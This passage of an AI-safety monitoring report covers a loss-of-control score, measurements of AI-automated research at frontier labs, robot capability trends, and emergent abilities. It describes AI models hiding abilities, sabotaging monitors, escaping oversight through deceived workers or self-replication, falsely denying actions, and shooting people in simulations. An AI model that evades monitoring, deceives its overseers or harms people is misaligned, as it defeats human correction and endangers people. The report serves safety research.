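| Monitoring evasion (E) | Situational awareness, hiding abilities in tests, deception, persuasion, sabotage of monitoring |

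Each aspect gets a score from 0 to 1, and each factor is the average of its aspects. The overall score is

loss-of-control score = M × C × E.

A model with M = 0.4, C = 0.6 and E = 0.5 scores 0.12. Because the factors are multiplied, a model with almost no misaligned motive gets a low score however capable it is. Multiplying also makes middling results look small. The 13 models scored between 0.06 and 0.17, and a model with about 0.55 on every factor would score 0.17.

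Ten of the thirteen models were downloadable, including five versions of Qwen. The other three, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, dated from late 2025, so the study did not cover the strongest models of its time. The models often recognised monitoring, averaging 0.71 for situational awareness, but acted against it less often, averaging 0.18 for hiding abilities and 0.21 for sabotage. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were similarly capable, but Gemini 3 Pro failed more often in simulated dangerous situations, which the researchers attribute to its greater tendency to evade monitoring. Three Qwen models showed 18% to 33% more misaligned motive when they reasoned at length before answering.

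To test whether the score predicts failures, the researchers built 20 simulated scenarios with 20 variants each. A model failed a case if it carried out the dangerous action and a monitoring model did not notice. Across the 13 models, the correlation between overall score and failure rate was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Because there were so few models, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 0.54 to 0.95. For individual scenarios the correlation was 0.57, so the score accounted for about a third of the variation.

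This is promising, but calling it "prediction" overstates the result. The researchers measured the scores and the failures on the same models, which does not show that one generation's scores can predict anything about the next. They also built each scenario around aspects already included in the score, and they used GPT-4.1 as the monitor, which is weaker than many of the models it monitored.

Some of the measurements are debatable too. In one scenario, the instructions tell the agent to keep a hidden copy of dangerous software, so a failure may show obedience more than any motive of the agent's own. One of the two curiosity tests counts how often a model asks the user to clarify an ambiguous request, which many users would consider good behaviour.

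The separate factors may be more useful than the total, because models can reach similar totals in different ways and need different remedies. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B only on the motives where it had scored badly, and its failure rate in the scenarios fell from 32% to 25%. Training on all five motives reduced the failure rate by the same amount but damaged the model's general abilities more. When the researchers also told the monitor which kinds of evasion the model was best at, the failure rate fell to 22%.

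## Measuring how much AI research is done by AI

Skill at hacking or deception makes a model dangerous in itself, but skill at AI research also speeds up the development of the next model and of every other ability that testers are watching for.

### A trend that speeds itself up

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback into three stages. A more capable model does more useful research work. That work, combined with the computing power for experiments, increases the total research effort. More effort produces a still more capable model, and the cycle repeats. AI companies call this recursive self-improvement.

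Suppose a capability index is 30 points below a threshold and rises by 15 points a year. At that pace, it will reach the threshold in 24 months. Now suppose that every 10 points gained makes research 1.5 times as fast. The first 10 points take 8 months, the next 10 take 5.3 and the last 10 take 3.6, so the index reaches the threshold after about 17 months. Someone who extrapolated from past progress would keep overestimating the time left. After 20 points, they would use the average pace so far to predict that the last 10 will take 6.7 months, nearly twice the actual time.

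AI's share of the research could therefore warn that an old trend is about to break. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that the evidence must come from inside AI companies.

### Anthropic's three measurements

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three figures for tracking how much AI research is done by AI. Days earlier, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a coordinated slowdown. Anthropic also gave its own values for the figures, which appear below as reported by 杨 in the Chinese news article *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*.

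| Measurement | What it counts | Published value |
|---|---|---|
| AI-led research | Share of AI research and development in which AI does most of the work | 26% in August 2026, under 1% in February |
| Oversight of agents | Share of agents' decisions that a live monitor blocked | About 1 in 47,000, from over 1 billion decisions in August |
| Allocation of compute | Share of research compute that went to safety | 6% in the week of 13–20 July, or 12% of AI-driven research alone |

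The figure for AI-led research uses Epoch AI's automation scale. At the "AI leads" level, a person gives high-level instructions and supervises while AI does most of the work. More than 90% of the research had reached at least the level below, "AI collaborates", but none was fully autonomous. About 30,000 agents were working at the company at once.

A share like this depends on how the company weights its tasks. If AI leads 26 of 100 tasks, but those tasks would take only a tenth of the researchers' time, its share is 26% by task count and 10% by time. The share also doesn't show which work AI has taken over. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the worry that AI will start making consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. A small rise that included those decisions could matter more than a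 large rise in routine programming.

The monitor's figure amounts to more than 21,000 blocked decisions in a month. As 杨 points out, it is not a rate of errors or of dangerous behaviour. The monitor would block 1 decision in 47,000 if that many were harmful and it caught them all, or if ten times as many were harmful and it caught a tenth of them. To tell the two cases apart, a company would have to plant harmful actions and count how many the monitor stops. A monitor that judges decisions one at a time may also miss harm that builds up over a long series of innocent-looking steps.

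Anthropic chose compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. An inspector can count chips, but someone still has to decide what qualifies as safety work, and a single week may not be typical. METR had planned to check the figure, but Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped the review of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic says it plans to give evaluators from several organisations enough access to monitor all three measurements.

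### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI had published its own figures eleven days earlier, but they measure different things. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day a human researcher worked. Until June, the agents' total running time had been less than the researchers' total working time. Running time is a poor measure of results, since an agent can spend a day on work that someone then throws away.

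Other figures in the same document show that the agents still depended on people. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of their output, and more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that, by its own metrics (Fortune, 2026), it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction.

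Tracking compute for only some of a company's models can exaggerate a slowdown. According to OpenAI's data, new security restrictions on its Astra models in August cut the number of chips assigned to reinforcement-learning work on them by 59.2% in a week. Researchers moved to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop, so the total hardly changed.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

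METR's assessment, published on 5 November 2026, went further than either company's own figures. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic. They held around 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

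Most of the team concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. AP (2026) summarised this as twice the pace of a year earlier, but the baseline is a 19-month period. METR was unsure how well the result applies to less clearly specified work.

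The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the capability index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. The 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

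Access to internal data let METR place unreleased models on the timeline by the day most employees could first use them. According to Mowshowitz, including the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. It also made a lasting change of pace look more likely than a single jump. However, Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which may make the later increase look larger than it is. The ratio across all developers was lower, at 1.4. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

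Not everyone on the team agreed about the doubling, and its cause is even less certain. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, but confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share, and one thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life".

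Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions but acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. Even the full evidence might be inconclusive, because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

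The assessors also faced pressures. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. METR learned more from the unpublished version, which gave a central estimate just below two and said a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The extra detail matters because two is Anthropic's own threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company's policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and requires that AI plausibly caused the increase. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part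 in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

### Staff reports, experiments and output

The simplest way to measure how much AI speeds up research is to ask the researchers. In informal emoji polls at Anthropic, staff estimated in October that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but estimated that the value of their work had increased by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. Speed can increase more than value because people spend some of the time they save on tasks that were not worth doing before.

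The wording of the question also matters. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes calling a speed-up fourfold only if the company would do equally well without AI if its technical staff could fit four hours of work into every hour. By that standard, the post calls a fourfold gain at Anthropic very unlikely. METR (2026) criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative.

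Researchers can avoid relying on people's impressions by randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI and comparing the times. But this has become difficult now that developers rely heavily on AI. METR (2026) reported in February that some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they could not use AI, and that one had completed none of the tasks assigned without it. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they could not easily say how long the task had taken. METR concluded that its estimate was probably a bad proxy for the real effect. Its later pilot compared a newer model with an older one, which avoids asking anyone to work without AI but measures only the newer model's gain over the older one.

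Trends in output can be measured without recruiting volunteers. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code a day to its software as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that, if the code is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents more than doubled researchers' effective output. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree. An index of AI capabilities measures something closer to the real product of AI research, but it does not show what caused a change. For instance, the acceleration Epoch AI found in 2024 coincided with the rise of reasoning models.

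### From faster coding to faster progress

If AI speeds up a fraction f of a job by a factor s, the whole job goes faster by

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s).

Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time (f = 0.5) and AI makes it ten times as fast (s = 10). The researcher then works 1 / 0.55 ≈ 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed, because choosing an idea, waiting for an experiment and judging the result would take as long as before. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort. Some of these tasks may stay hard to automate because, according to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning is difficult to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

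Researchers change their mix of work as AI makes coding faster, but the formula assumes the mix stays the same. One Anthropic researcher told METR that some experiments were once not worth the day or two of programming they needed, and that people now test many more ideas with AI's help. Faster coding may therefore contribute more to research than the formula estimates, provided there are enough chips to run the extra experiments.

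Cotra reasons in the other direction, estimating how much more labour it would take to double overall progress. Models improve through better methods and more training compute. If methods supply 60% of the growth and compute 40%, then doubling the total while compute grows as before requires the contribution from methods to rise from 60 to 160, or 2.7-fold. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so a 2.7-fold increase needs about seven times the labour. Cotra's own range is four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

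Cotra remarks that this lines up surprisingly well with the staff's figure of 12. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, since the polls were so informal and the calculation assumes no extra growth in the compute available for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes that assumption, using a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

progress in methods ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

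If research compute stays constant, doubling progress takes 3.5 times the labour (2^(1/0.55)). If research compute doubles too, it takes only twice the labour. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips, and that accounting for this cuts AI's direct share of the acceleration to less than half. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle the dispute, because experiments also use chips. The shares that Anthropic published don't settle it either, because the dispute is about how fast the total grew.

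Whether AI labour or experiments limit progress affects how much lead time is left. If AI labour alone can drive progress, each better model speeds up development of the next, but if experiments are the limit, the pace depends on how quickly the company can obtain chips. Davidson accepts that more labour brought roughly a doubling without compute running short, which rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but still thinks compute could become the limit later. Davidson therefore sees the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating.

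## Tracking robots and the AI models that run them

Chips may limit how fast AI research speeds up, and people staff the factories that make them and maintain the grid that powers them. An AI system can design a chip or plan a repair, but people still do most of the physical work. Robots that could take over that work would weaken an important check on AI systems.

### Could robots end AI's dependence on human labour?

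A robot acts on the world directly, so a bad decision can injure someone before anyone has reviewed it, whereas a person usually decides whether to act on a chatbot's output.

For loss of control, dependence on human labour probably matters more. As long as data centres need people to replace failed parts, run power stations and make new chips, an AI system that escaped oversight could keep running only while enough people kept working for it. Robots that could do all this work and build more robots would remove that need.

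To keep production going without people, robots would have to do nearly all of the work, from mining, chemicals and chip-making to transport, construction and repair. If robots supplied 95% of the labour but nobody had automated the other 5%, production would still stop without people. The number of robots is therefore a poor measure of how much production depends on people. A better measure would be how many power stations, mines, chip plants and robot factories can run without staff, including for repairs, and for how long.

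One sound objection is that software alone could be enough to cause a loss of control, so a shortage of robots does not prove safety. An AI system could pay contractors over the internet or deceive employees into doing physical work for it, and the program in the Palisade demonstration spread across three continents without a robot. People could in principle cut the power, but if the copies ran on computers that hospitals and banks also needed, doing so would be ruinously expensive. The 2026 definition already counts an "extremely costly" recovery as loss of control. Robots have more to do with whether the loss would be permanent, since a system that relies on deceived workers could lose their help if they found out.

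Robots are still limited, and others think they are too limited to matter yet, but both their number and the abilities of the models that run them are changing quickly. A market study by Interact Analysis, described in Robotics 24/7's *Humanoid robot revenue to reach $15 billion by 2035*, found that demand for humanoids, robots shaped roughly like people, comes from small deployments, subsidies and partnerships. Few customers buy them to save on labor costs. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) adds that mechanical hands are far less dexterous than human ones and that a strong wind can knock over an advanced humanoid.

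### Counting robots

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026) counted about 5 million industrial robots at work in the world's factories in 2025 and more than 600,000 new installations that year. The total grew by 9%. At that rate, it would double in about eight years. Most of these robots repeat a single task, such as spray-painting cars.

Humanoids are far fewer but are multiplying much faster. Rachman and colleagues give shipments of about 2,500 in 2024 and a projected 82,000 in 2026. The doubling time is the number of months that passed, divided by the number of doublings:

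24 / log₂(82,000 / 2,500) = 24 / 5.04 ≈ 4.8 months.

This figure of about five months depends on a projection of humanoid robot shipments, and research firms disagree about how many to expect. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* reports that Smart Analytics Global expects nearly 60,000 in 2026. Berg Insight, whose estimate appears in I-Connect007, expects only 16,000.

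| Estimate for 2026 | Shipments | Doubling time since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Rachman and colleagues | 82,000 | 4.8 months |
| Smart Analytics Global | 60,000 | 5.2 months |
| Berg Insight | 16,000 | 9.0 months |

Berg Insight's figure for the whole year is lower than other counts for the first half alone, probably because Berg Insight uses a narrower definition of a humanoid or older data. Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 in those six months, and Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* gives more than 22,000.

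Comparing the first halves of 2025 and 2026 avoids relying on a projection. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) reports roughly 5,100 shipments in the first half of 2025 and about 19,100 in the first half of 2026, a doubling every 6.3 months. Growth may slow. Smart Analytics Global expects 500,000 shipments in 2030, which would require a doubling only every 16 months after 2026.

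It is also unclear what people use the robots for. TechNode reports that industrial and commercial uses made up over 70% of shipments. According to Counterpoint Research, entertainment, research and training data collection made up over 60%, and manufacturing only 13%. Both could be right if "commercial" includes robots that companies hire out to perform at events. The 13% figure is more relevant for monitoring dependence on human labour.

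Tracking production capacity would give an earlier warning than tracking shipments, because a company has to build and equip a factory before it can ship robots. Data from China would matter most. Chinese companies made more than 97% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, and two of them, AgiBot and Unitree, made about three-quarters. China also has around 2 million industrial robots and has put robotics at the centre of its industrial plan for 2026–2030, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026).

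### Forecasts that missed in both directions

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) collects published predictions of when household or general-purpose robots would arrive, many of which were far too optimistic. For example, a Wall Street analyst said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and South Korea's information minister expected in 2005 that every Korean household would have a robot by 2020.

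Recent forecasts of humanoid robot shipments have been too low. ABI Research's *Humanoid Robot Market Value* forecast 1,000 shipments in 2025, but the research firm IDC later counted around 18,000, according to CGTN (2026). Omdia's *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* (2024) gave a date two years too late. Omdia counted 13,000 shipments in 2025, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026). Morgan Stanley began 2026 with a forecast of 14,000 shipments in China that year, doubled it to 28,000 and then raised it to 50,000, according to Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* (2026).

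Rising shipments don't show that the old predictions were right, because companies can sell thousands of robots for shows and research before any can clean a house. Expert opinion about useful robots has also changed. Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, said recently that three years earlier he would not have expected robots in daily life within his lifetime. A year after that, he would have said perhaps ten years, and he now expects five to ten. Revisions this large are a reason to measure robots' abilities regularly instead of planning around a date.

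### From robot-trained models to general ones

Until recently, a language model connected to a robot mostly did the planning. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes SayCan, a 2022 Google system that could break "clean up the spill" into steps such as finding a rag, but needed other software to move the arm. A year later, Google researchers further trained a language model that could process images, using 130,000 robot demonstrations. The result, RT-2, was the first vision-language-action model, a type that outputs movements instead of sentences.

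Such models have since become much more versatile. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced a model that controls an entire humanoid, including a hand that can tie knots. A smaller version runs on the robot itself and can adapt to a new two-armed body within hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples.

In September 2026, researchers found that a general model could control robots without being trained to do so. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released that month, on 42 simulated tasks with 50 attempts at each. At every turn, the model received three camera images, the positions of the robot's arms and a record of its previous moves, and had to give a target position for one or both grippers. Simple software then worked out the joint movements, without using a robot-trained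 model.

Astra succeeded in 22.5% of the attempts, more than any of the 40 robot-trained models on the public leaderboard, the best of which reached 19.3%. GPT-5.5, which was already available in May, succeeded in 0.9% with the same software. Astra's success rate was therefore 25 times that of GPT-5.5, though both are general models released within the same year.

Astra's average conceals very uneven results:

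| Task | Astra | Best robot-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 60% | 0.7% |
| Arrange digits to form the largest number | 60% | 4.7% |
| Pour liquid into a cup | 4% | 42% |
| Insert tubes into a rack | 0% | 59.3% |
| Build a tower | 2% | 78.7% |

Astra did well on tasks that required understanding and badly on those that required precision, reacting to movement or coordinating both arms. The comparison slightly favours Astra, because Zhang and colleagues gave it written task descriptions that the other models did not have. But a different test had a similar result. In *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026), an agent based on Astra saw one demonstration of each task, succeeded 46.7% of the time and placed third against eight models trained on 6,600 demonstrations of the same tasks.

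Astra is also slow and expensive. Huxiu's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Astra took 18.56 seconds to decide on a movement, and four hours and $55 to put some pens in a holder. By comparison, a loading step on one of BMW's production lines takes 37 seconds. The model is too large to run on a robot, so it depends on a network connection. One researcher Williams interviewed thinks a single large model could eventually do both the reasoning and the movement, while another thinks Astra reacts too slowly to take over robotics.

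Developers have already found ways around the delay. One is to divide the work between models. According to Huxiu, success rose from 5.8% to 25.8% when Astra only reviewed movements that a robot-trained model proposed. The Galbot Team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) found that sharing control with a robot-trained model cut token use by 45%. Another is to have a general model write a program in advance. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) describes a two-armed robot that ran programs developed with Claude Opus 5.5, without the model's help during the trials.

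A software release can change what existing robots do. Huxiu's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026) quotes Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, as saying that his team connected its robot software to Astra on the day Astra was released, and that the software's benchmark results rose to about 99% overnight. An observer who tracked only the hardware would have had no warning. To get any advance warning, testers have to try new general models on robots before release, as they already test the models' hacking abilities.

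### Dexterity, unfamiliar settings and unsupervised work

Giving each new model the same tasks is a useful test. In August 2025, Anthropic asked employees with no background in robotics to operate a robot dog, and found that Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks alone because it got stuck connecting to the robot. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the experiment ten months later and found that Claude Opus 4.7, working without human help, was about 20 times as fast as the fastest human team on the tasks that the participants had completed. They add that language models are still far from solving robotics.

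Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tests both dexterity and how well skills transfer to new settings. Each model practises a task five times with a simulated humanoid, then attempts it in ten scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts, keeping only its notes and code from practice. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts across ten tasks, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Every model could walk the robot to a goal, but together they put only five dishes in a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. Handling cloth and crockery may therefore be a better indicator of progress towards household work than walking, which no longer distinguishes the models.

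How long a robot can work unsupervised depends on its reliability. Rachman and colleagues give the example of a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and moves as intended 99% of the time, which leads to 100 mistakes a day. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of n movements without one is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to one half after 69 movements, or about ten minutes for a robot that works around the clock. To have an even chance of a whole day without a mistake, the robot could make only one in about 14,000 movements.

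A robot can correct many mistakes itself, so the most informative measure is probably the average time between human interventions. Companies that operate robots could record this time during ordinary use. Parada reports that Google's robots can now carry out tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions, still well short of a working day.

### How models behave when they control a body

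Most safety tests of language models use text. In December 2026, Bhamidipaty and colleagues, some of whom were Anthropic employees or research fellows, checked whether good results in text carry over to robots. They tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday scenarios, first as written hypotheticals and then with the model controlling a simulated robot.

The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in text, but when running the robot they often misunderstood their surroundings and did much worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had.

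Bhamidipaty and colleagues warn that these are not real-world rates, because they designed the scenarios to expose failures. More runs would only make the estimates for these scenarios more precise. A model that hands over a knife because it has misunderstood the scene lacks an ability, and better models may stop making this mistake. A false denial is more worrying for loss of control, since people need accurate reports to correct a robot they are not watching. The comparison with text is the most useful result for monitoring, because it suggests that a model's good record as a chatbot is weak evidence that it will run a robot safely.

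Models also seem more likely to obey dangerous orders than their reputation for refusing suggests. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a test by the group Robocurve in which three models controlling real robot arms received five hazardous instructions. They explicitly refused in only 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. Lindahl (2025) reports that models overwhelmingly approved a command to take a wheelchair or cane away from its user.

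A robot's behaviour can change greatly when its operator installs a different model. *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) simulated an armed delivery robot whose only task was to deliver a package. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who blocked the entrance in 21 of 30 runs. In another scene, Gemini 4 Neon shot a man who was beating a worker in 20 of 30 runs. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone. That is encouraging, but a model that shoots no one in 30 runs of a scene could still have a true shooting rate of up to about 10% in that scene.

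### Robots that share a model

When many robots depend on the same model, their failures are no longer independent. AgiBot shipped 8,400 robots in the first half of 2026. If a fault struck each of them at random once in 10,000 days, it would affect about one robot a day, and technicians could deal with it. But if they all ran the same model, a faulty or malicious update could affect all 8,400 within hours. Gemini Robotics 2 also lets different robots communicate and work as a team, so a mistake by one robot could spread to others that way.

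Monitors could track how many robots run the same model, who can update them remotely and how quickly an operator can restore the previous version. They should also test whether the robots can be stopped locally. Cutting the connection to a data centre may not stop a robot, because it may have a smaller model on board or, like the one that ran Claude's programs, may need no model while it works.

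### What robot safety rules check

Robot safety rules mainly ask whether a particular machine is likely to hurt someone. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and applicable from January 2027, requires manufacturers to assess a machine's hazards before they sell it, including hazards from behaviour that evolves through machine learning. Anyone who later makes a "substantial modification", physical or digital, takes on the manufacturer's duties and has to assess the machine again. Connecting an old robot to a much stronger model could qualify if it created new hazards that required new protective measures. But the definition covers only changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, so a company that had planned for new models might avoid a fresh assessment.

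The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised its main safety standards for industrial robots in 2025. They include rules on emergency stops, speed, barriers and the force of contact with people. A humanoid poses an extra problem because it may fall over when someone cuts its power. The same year, an ISO group was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to keep their balance.

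A Chinese industry standard from 2025 comes closest to measuring capability. It grades humanoid robots on five levels, L1 to L5, for perception, decision-making, physical performance and cooperation. Each grade describes one product at one time, but a public record of successive robots' grades could indicate how capability is growing. The European regulation and the ISO standards do not track how capability grows from one generation to the next, and none of the three sets a level of general capability at which regulators must respond.

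*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concerned physical safety, with less attention to cybersecurity and standards, which lagged behind the technology. *Physical AI commercialization's safety gap* (Hsu, 2026) argues that existing frameworks suit predictable machines in controlled environments, not robots that make their own decisions in changing ones.

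The older rules are still valuable. Parada reports that Gemini Robotics 2 can stop a robot safely when someone comes too close, as standards for robots that work beside people require. But that stop depends on the model detecting the person. A force or speed limit built into the motors would still hold after a software update, even if nobody had tested the new model.

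## Why dangerous gains can be missed in advance

Most safeguards depend on someone noticing a dangerous ability in time, and testers can miss one even when they are looking for it. A force limit built into a robot's motor is an exception, because it works whether or not anyone has noticed the ability.

### Smooth progress that looks sudden

If a task has 50 independent steps that must all succeed, a model that completes each one with probability p completes the whole task with probability p⁵⁰. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.99 increases that chance from about 0.5% to about 60%. The table shows how the chance changes if each new generation of models halves the error rate per step.

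| Generation | Errors per step | Chance of completing all 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 0.001% |
| Second | 10% | 0.5% |
| Third | 5% | 8% |
| Fourth | 2.5% | 28% |
| Fifth | 1.25% | 53% |

If a tester has each of the first two generations attempt the whole task 100 times, both will probably fail every time, even though the second makes half as many errors as the first.

This arithmetic was central to a dispute about "emergent" abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it couldn't have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a test of simple arithmetic, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then did far better. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at about 10²³. GPT-3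 also did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the network's design was the cause, but a later Google model, PaLM, succeeded with a similar design and about eight times the compute.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps came from the scoring. In one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scores. One gives credit only if the answer matches exactly, the other only if the model ranks the right option first. A model that gets each digit right with probability p gets an L-digit answer right with probability about p^L, which is the formula above with digits instead of steps. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the same GPT-3 answers by counting wrong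 digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also generated more questions and found that even the smallest models did better than chance, which the original tests had too few questions to show.

The reply did not settle the matter. Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that exact matching can hide gradual improvement, but they pointed out that jumps also occur in classification tasks, where a lack of partial credit cannot be the whole explanation. Du and colleagues used a continuous measure, the probability that partly trained models gave to the right answer. On two exam-style tests, this measure still did not improve until the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists did not think the "mirage" paper had fully dispelled the idea of emergence. According to Bengio and colleagues, researchers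 still disagree about how unpredictable these leaps are.

For monitoring, it matters less which side is right than whether testers can find a measure that rises early. The harm of a cyberattack comes from the completed attack, even if the attacker improved smoothly at each step. Scoring the steps separately can give some warning. In the Palisade experiment on self-replication, Claude Opus 4.5 copied the weights in 86% of runs three months before Opus 4.6 could usually complete the whole sequence. But Schaeffer and colleagues chose smooth scores for tasks on which a jump had already occurred, which is easier than choosing them beforehand. Scoring also doesn't explain every jump, since the jump by Claude Mythos Preview appeared in an index built from many tests.

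### Predicting test results from compute and loss

Developers can't forecast a model's abilities as well as its pretraining loss, so they may not know about a dangerous ability before they train the model. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, explain why abilities are harder to forecast. On a multiple-choice question, the probability a model gives to the right answer tends to rise steadily with compute, but its score also depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 10% and the most likely wrong answer 5%, while a larger model gives them 20% and 25%. The larger model gets the question wrong even though it gives the right answer twice the probability that the small model does.

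On one science test, the logarithm of the right answer's probability had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. When the researchers measured that probability relative to the wrong options, the share fell to 40%, and scoring each answer as simply right or wrong weakened the relationship further. Using a continuous score did not restore the relationship, which weakens the case for the remedy Schaeffer had proposed a year earlier, at least for multiple-choice tests.

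Averages over a whole test are easier to predict than single questions. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted the curve

−ln Q = A / C^α,

where Q is the share of correct answers, adjusted for guessing, and C is the training compute. Suppose a model scores 30%, so that −ln Q is 1.20. If α is 0.2, ten times as much compute divides this by 10^0.2 ≈ 1.58. The result is 0.76, which corresponds to a score of 47%. Using only smaller runs, the researchers, who worked at Apple, predicted scores on twelve tests for runs up to 6.7 times as large. They were off by 2 percentage points on average and by 5.6 on the worst test, a set of school mathematics problems.

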